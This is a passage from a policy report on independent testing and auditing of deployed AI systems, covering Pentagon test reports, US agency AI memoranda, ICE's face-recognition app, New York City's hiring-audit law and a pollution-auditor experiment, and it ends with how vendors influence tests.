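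Security is a weak reason for hiding these reports, because they were written for the public. The law requires an unclassified version that can be distributed without restriction, and POGO argues that a separate statute obliges the Pentagon to make such reports public. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. Congress still receives its copies, so the rule that nobody may alter the Director's reports still applies. But a researcher who wants to compare a weapon's test results with its maker's claims now has to rely on a campaign group's archive.

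### Civilian agencies and the White House memoranda

No statute like section 4171 covers the AI that civilian agencies use, for example to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. These agencies' duty to test comes from memoranda issued by the White House budget office, which don't apply to national security systems.

The 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, covered AI that affected people's safety or rights. Agencies had to test it in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. They were not supposed to use a system unless the results showed that it would bring its expected benefits with its risks under control. An official or board with no direct part in developing the system then had to carry out an independent evaluation. This was mainly a review of documents, including the agency's own test results, and the reviewer could work for the same agency. It was a far weaker check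 than the Director's power to reject a test plan before the test begins.

The 2025 replacement, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must still test a system before using it, and the tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. But the budget office dropped the instruction that tests imitate the conditions of use. A benefits agency could probably comply by running fraud software on last year's claims, without checking whether its investigators trust the software too much. The independent review is now part of a broader impact assessment.

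| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI affecting safety or rights | "High-impact" AI |
| Test conditions | As close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent check | Separate evaluation inside the agency | Part of the impact assessment |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Who can waive a requirement | Agency's chief AI officer | Agency's chief AI officer |

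Under both memoranda, an agency that can't inspect the vendor's model may test it by sending it queries, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Sending queries is much better, because an agency that hands over its data lets the vendor run the test and can't reuse that data for a fair test later.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office. This power is reasonable for emergencies, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, and "critical operations" could describe much of what a law enforcement agency does. The 2025 memorandum also exempts small, temporary pilots.

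Agencies were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements by April 2026. The agencies' 2025 AI inventories, which include information on how they manage the risks of these systems, came out shortly before the deadline, so they can't show which agencies met it. It is unconfirmed how many did, or whether any switched off a system because nobody had tested it.

### Face recognition at Homeland Security

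The Department of Homeland Security once had a stricter rule of its own. Its September 2023 directive required every use of face recognition to be tested for bias and prohibited officers from taking law enforcement action based on a match alone. In January 2025 the department published test results for several uses, mostly at airports and borders, where travellers usually stand still and face the camera.

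The directive disappeared from the department's website later that year. It is unconfirmed whether the department formally repealed it or replaced it with another testing rule.

Since May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have had a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which they use for face recognition in the street. The app photographs a person and searches government pictures for a match. The department's 2025 inventory lists it as high-impact and already deployed, with NEC as the vendor. According to ICE's entry, the impact assessment was still to come, although the 2025 memorandum calls for one before deployment.

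No published field test of the app has been found. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that officers in Oregon scanned the same woman twice and got two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but a field test should measure this kind of failure. Such errors could have severe consequences. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told his committee's staff that they treat a match as definitive, even when a birth certificate contradicts it.

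The British tests suggest checking for false matches among people who aren't in the database. When the National Physical Laboratory ran phone searches with NEC's software against about 178,000 pictures, the wrong matches came from such people. Mobile Fortify has access to 200 million pictures, according to 404 Media. Suppose its software makes one false match in 100 million comparisons, about the rate implied by the laboratory's results for Essex Police's system. If the app searched all 200 million pictures, a person who wasn't among them would have about an 86% chance of matching somebody. ICE may well search a smaller set or use a stricter threshold, and a test would have to use the same settings as ICE does.

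Such a test would be fairly simple. ICE could recruit volunteers whose identities it knew, including several hundred who weren't in the database, and have ordinary officers photograph them outdoors with their usual phones. Testers would count the wrong names and record what the officers decided to do about each one.

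## Choosing the tester and limiting the vendor's influence

If Immigration and Customs Enforcement tested Mobile Fortify itself, it would be judging an app that its officers already use on the street. A bad result would embarrass the agency and might help lawyers challenge past arrests. The agency could still run an honest test, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

### Six questions for judging independence

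A contract can call a tester independent when it isn't, so it helps to ask about the practical arrangements.

- Who selects the tester? A vendor that can choose will tend to avoid strict testers.
- Who pays? A tester that hopes for more work next year has a reason to please the client.
- Who sets the criteria? The choice of threshold, conditions and pass mark can decide much of the result before the test begins.
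- Who controls access and data? A tester can't examine versions, settings or records that it never sees.
- Who publishes? A body that can hold back a report can hide a bad result.
- Who can cut the tester's budget? A tester may report honestly once and then lose the money to do it again.

The table gives the usual answers for the regimes described so far.

| Regime | Selects tester | Pays | Sets criteria | Controls access and data | Publishes | Can cut budget |
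|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: face matching | Agency | Agency | Agency, following vendor's guidance | Agency; vendor chooses how outsiders get access | Nobody has to | Agency |
| Colorado's waiver; Virginia | Legislature chose NIST | Federal government | NIST; Virginia adds a pass mark | NIST | NIST | Federal government |
| Britain: police face matching | Police or Home Office | Police or Home Office | Police and laboratory | Police | Laboratory, police or Home Office | Police or Home Office |
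| US and EU: medical devices | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, within regulators' rules | Manufacturer | Regulator's summary in US; EU summaries only for implants and riskiest devices | Manufacturer |
| California: driverless cars | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; state sets mileage | Manufacturer | State gives mileage | Manufacturer |
| EU: automated vehicles | Manufacturer, from designated services | Manufacturer | EU rules and approval authority | Manufacturer; authority can add tests | Reports go to authority | Manufacturer, by switching service |
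| EU AI Act: tests on the public | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, in a plan sent to the authority | Vendor | Nobody has to | Vendor |
| France: video surveillance trial | State | State | Evaluation committee | Police and transport operators | State | State |
| US: major weapons | Congress, by statute | The weapon's programme | Director; contractor barred | Military testers | Director, to Congress | Secretary of Defense and Congress |
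| US: civilian agencies' AI | Agency | Agency | Agency, under White House memorandum | Agency or vendor | Agency, in an inventory | Agency |

The choice of criteria probably matters more than who pays for the test, although payment gets the most attention. Even a scrupulous tester can measure the wrong thing, and paying for a test doesn't always give the payer control over the findings. The maker of the diabetic eye test paid for a trial that it could do little to influence, and British police paid for testing that produced unwelcome findings about their own software.

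### Should the vendor see the test data?

Washington State and the Department of Defense take opposite approaches to sharing test data with vendors. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050 Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020), the vendor receives the method and data behind a finding of bias, while the Department of Defense keeps its independent test data from developers.

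The two also differ on what the vendor must reveal. The Pentagon's testers are supposed to seek access even to the developer's computing environment. Vendors in Washington don't have to disclose proprietary data, so they may learn more about the test than the tester learns about their product.

Washington's approach is fairer to a vendor that has 90 days to respond to a finding of bias, because a vendor with the pictures can point out the tester's mistakes. If 2% of the picture pairs labelled as the same person actually show two different people, perfect software will seem to miss 2% of matches. The vendor's engineers can also study the real failures and may notice, for example, that most of the faces are underexposed.

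Once the vendor has the test pictures, the tester needs new ones to check the repair. Disclosure also sends photographs of the test subjects to a company they may never have heard of. A laboratory that holds visa pictures or mugshots in confidence might be unable to hand them over, and the law has no provision for this. The vendor could then argue that it has no duty to fix a difference it can't reproduce.

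The Pentagon's testers can reuse their hidden data to check each new version. But engineers who learn only that the system fails in snow have less information for fixing it than engineers who can see the pictures, and labelling errors may go unnoticed for longer. Under the manual, developers and testers also share a separate test set, which solves part of this problem.

Hidden data can also leak. The manual calls for a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, and the programme manager sets up this role with the testers. Since the manager wants the weapon to succeed, the testers should insist on an agent who doesn't answer to the programme. Even without a leak, a developer learns a little about the hidden data from each score it receives, which is one reason to keep adding new examples.

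A tester in Washington could get most of the benefits of both approaches by dividing the pictures at random before starting. The tester would use one half for the test, disclose that half to the vendor if there was a problem, and save the other half for the repaired version. If the false match rate for one group then falls from 6% to 1% on the disclosed pictures but only to 5% on the others, the vendor has mostly fitted its software to the test. Halving the sample widens the margin of error by about 40%, so the tester needs more pictures to begin with.

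### New York City's hiring law

New York City lets companies choose their tester but defines who qualifies. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. In practice, the law has applied since July 2023.

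The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, using an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group.

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

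US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool finds people who can do the job, so software that picked applicants at random would do very well.

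An auditor isn't independent if it has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it can't have an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool, or a significant financial interest in either. Neither the law nor the city's rule specifies who pays. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise nobody could hire an auditor. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes hiring the auditor as the employer's job. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor supplies the data. Either way, a company that wants a good result can choose the auditor and switch to a different one the next year.

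The auditor normally has to use historical data from the tool's use on real candidates, which makes the audit more realistic than a benchmark test. But the data can come from several employers, and pooling it can hide a problem at one of them. For example, if one employer's tool selects 20 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.5. If the other employers in the pool selected 450 of 900 applicants from each group, the combined ratio is 0.98. The employer is allowed to rely on the combined ratio as long as it contributed its own data.

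If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The published summary must explain where the test data came from, but the rule sets no standard for its quality. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found test data in 16% of the reports they collected for *Auditing the Audits*. In some cases, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores did not show how the tool treats anyone.

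### How many employers comply

Few employers have published an audit. After searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their software, so outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, takes its title from this problem. Compliance is easier to judge among employers that had already published an audit. The researchers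 could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though an audit is valid for just one year.

About 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true figure could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. If they instead resembled the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

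Three firms wrote more than half the reports. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Its clients may all have had good tools, clients with bad results may not have published them, or the auditor may have been lenient.

### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper. Some concerned the auditor's independence, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.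 All 32 companies had published something, so the review didn't cover the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working complaints system would have been a weak safeguard, because applicants who never learn about a tool are unlikely to complain that nobody audited it.

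The city cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the 17 violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, though their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit.

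Under Local Law 144, an employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could lead to about $546,000 in fines. The department now has more staff and money and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the department has fined anyone under the law.

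### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order required many polluting factories to hire a private firm to measure their emissions each year. The rules already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, and the regulator could ban dishonest auditors. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

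Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe an experiment with 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They left about half under the old system. For the other 233, they made three changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They sent technical experts to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within about a week.

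In the second year, they also paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of the experts' own readings. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so the auditors still gave too many factories a narrow pass, but far fewer than before. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study.

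The factories' average reading on one measure of water pollution also fell by half, and other pollutants fell by less. The audits and repeat visits cost roughly $580 more per factory each year. In a separate part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled the number of government inspections at some factories, but found no significant fall in pollution.

The experiment is good evidence that the package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed. For instance, random assignment might do little without repeat visits. The researchers thought their results would apply to environmental regulation across India, but less so to the largest factories, whose auditors were mostly big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect.

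### How far the results apply to AI testing

New York's auditors have much the same incentives as Gujarat's, and the city could copy the scheme fairly easily. Employers or vendors would pay into a pool, and the city would assign the auditors. Repeating an audit would be cheap because it mainly involves recalculating selection rates from the original records.

The city would have to check a larger share of the work, though, because each auditor produces few reports. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked. New York's 11 auditors produced an average of four reports each. At the same rate, an auditor who falsified all four would have only a 59% chance of facing a check. To raise that to 90%, the city would need to check about 44% of reports.

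To repeat a test of face matching in the street, testers have to hire volunteers again and wait for similar weather. An outside team could instead repeat one session and replay the video from the others. Assigning laboratories at random would also be difficult, since few can do this work. A government could still choose the laboratory, as long as the police force that wants the cameras doesn't make the choice.

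Two other differences matter more. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a limit set by law, whereas AI testers often have to decide what to measure. An honest auditor assigned at random would still produce a useless result from a test the vendor had designed. Factories also had reason to fear penalties if an accurate report showed they had broken the limit. Accurate audits would put less pressure on New York employers, because Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit any level of bias.

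### Four routes of influence

A company can influence a test before anyone chooses the tester, by helping to shape the law. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying influenced which tools Local Law 144 covers and helped keep the law focused on race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age. Lobbying is legal, and companies often know which definitions would be unworkable. But a narrow definition can help a vendor more than a friendly auditor can, because tools outside the definition don't have to be audited.

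Substituting an easier test has a similar effect. Auditors in New York did this when they used random numbers instead of applicants' scores, although it is unclear whether any vendor asked them to. Colorado's waiver is another example, though no vendor is known to have requested it. Volkswagen instead programmed its cars to detect the official test.

A vendor can also control access to information. In the Bridges case, NEC kept the details of its training data secret. Gerchick and colleagues report that New York's auditors also described difficulty getting the data they needed.

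The clearest case of weakening a tester afterwards is the Pentagon's decision in 2025 to cut more than half the staff of its testing office. The pressure came from the government, and no vendor is known to have influenced the decision, though contractors may have welcomed a smaller office.

Rules that limit the vendor's influence don't restrain the deployer. British police leaders reversed a threshold change that had reduced bias in Cognitec's software because police forces wanted more leads. Keeping Cognitec out of the test would have made no difference. The French transport operators who seldom counted missed events were not vendors either.

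A deployer is a better check on the vendor before buying the system than after. A police force still comparing products wants to know which one misses the fewest people. Once it has signed the contract and announced the cameras, a poor result embarrasses the force as well as the vendor. Independent testing is therefore most useful after purchase, although results are easier to act on before it.

The tester's protection against government pressure has to come from outside the department that uses the system. A legislature can set a minimum budget for the tester for several years, require it to publish on a fixed date, and receive the full report directly. A later legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so publicly.

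### What vendors should be allowed to do

Excluding vendors completely would make some tests worse. Their engineers know how to install the system and may recognise a fault that would take an outsider days to find. If a tester mounts a camera at the wrong angle, the result will be unfair to the vendor and useless to the buyer.

Before the first session, the vendor should therefore install the system and confirm in writing that it works. After that, the vendor's staff should do only what they will do in normal use, as in US weapons tests. The tester should record every change.

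Vendors should also be able to comment on the test plan, since they may notice that a proposed threshold makes no sense for their product. The tester can publish the comments and explain which ones it accepted. After the test, the vendor can reply to the report but not edit it. The United States Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter similarly lets the armed services send Congress their concerns about the testing director's annual report within 45 days.

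Trade secrets are a good reason to protect source code and training methods, but not to hide error rates. A tester can measure error rates without seeing how the software works, as NIST does in its benchmark. Finding the cause of an error may require more access, which the vendor can give under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should cover the product's design and leave the tester free to publish the results.

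Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Small agencies and employers can't each pay for a large test, but a vendor can spread the expense over all its customers. So it makes sense for the vendor to pay for a shared test of the software, though the money can go into a pool and somebody else can choose the tester. Each customer would still pay for a small test of its own.
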